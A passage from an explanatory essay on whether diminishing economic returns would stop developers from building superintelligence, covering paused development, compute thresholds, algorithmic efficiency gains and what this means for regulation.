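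A halt would be permanent only if every company and government capable of taking the next step declined it in every later year. A developer that resumed could make up much of the lost time if it had kept adding chips in the meantime. In Gan's model, halving the share of compute that goes to research delays the end of the 18-month race by only about four months, partly because the slower companies have more compute when they reach each later stage.

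An unprofitable next step is therefore not enough to stop developers permanently. They would stop for good only if costs stopped falling while still above the value to every possible buyer, if further intelligence became worthless even to rivals and armies, or if governments banned further development and kept enforcing the ban.

### What people infer for policy

Some people conclude that superintelligence needs no special rules because markets will never fund it. If they are right, such rules would bring little benefit. Companies would still have to pay to comply, which large ones can afford more easily than small ones, and officials would have less time for problems such as bias or lost jobs. Thorstad opens his paper with a similar complaint from a panel of AI researchers, who thought speculation about extreme outcomes distracted from more immediate questions.

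This conclusion depends on the fourth premise, and on the halt coming early enough and lasting. Even then, developers in a market would stop when development became unprofitable rather than when it became dangerous, since they don't bear all of the harm they might cause.

Others also accept that returns diminish but draw the opposite conclusion. They hold that narrower tools would deliver most of the benefit, so giving up superintelligence would sacrifice little, but that competition will lead developers to build it unless governments intervene. Jones and Tonetti's formula gives them some support, because nearly all the gain from automating cognitive work arrives well before productivity becomes infinite. But the formula leaves out inventions that only a more capable system could make, and people with incurable diseases might lose the most without them. It could also be hard to separate narrow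 tools from general ones, since developers often build both from the same model.

Developers that decided to stop would find it difficult. Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. It covers safety controls and audits, but Gan notes that it does not limit the speed of development. Companies that agreed to slow down might break competition law, and each would gain by secretly going faster.

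Governments would also need to regularly tighten limits on the size of training runs. The European Union and the United States have focused on models trained with more than 10^25 and 10^26 operations respectively. Gundlach and colleagues warn that limiting compute may not keep frontier abilities from spreading. If algorithms become 2.8 times as efficient each year, an ability that takes 10^27 operations today will take 10^26 in a little over two years. The researchers suggest that governments might have to regulate data, algorithms or research breakthroughs instead, which are much harder to monitor than data centres.

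Thorstad adds that slower progress would give people more time to respond, and that later generations might be richer and better informed. Safety work designed for today's systems could be irrelevant to theirs. This is a good reason to wait if superintelligence is far away, but it could be close even without explosive self-improvement, because developers have also made rapid progress by spending more.

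If governments prohibit a system that no one would have funded, they lose mainly the cost of enforcement, but if they rely on the market to stop development and it doesn't, they may have to write rules after the system exists. How much enforcement is worth paying for depends on how likely developers are to stop without a ban and how much harm a superintelligence could do. The economics of returns to intelligence can help estimate only how likely developers are to stop.
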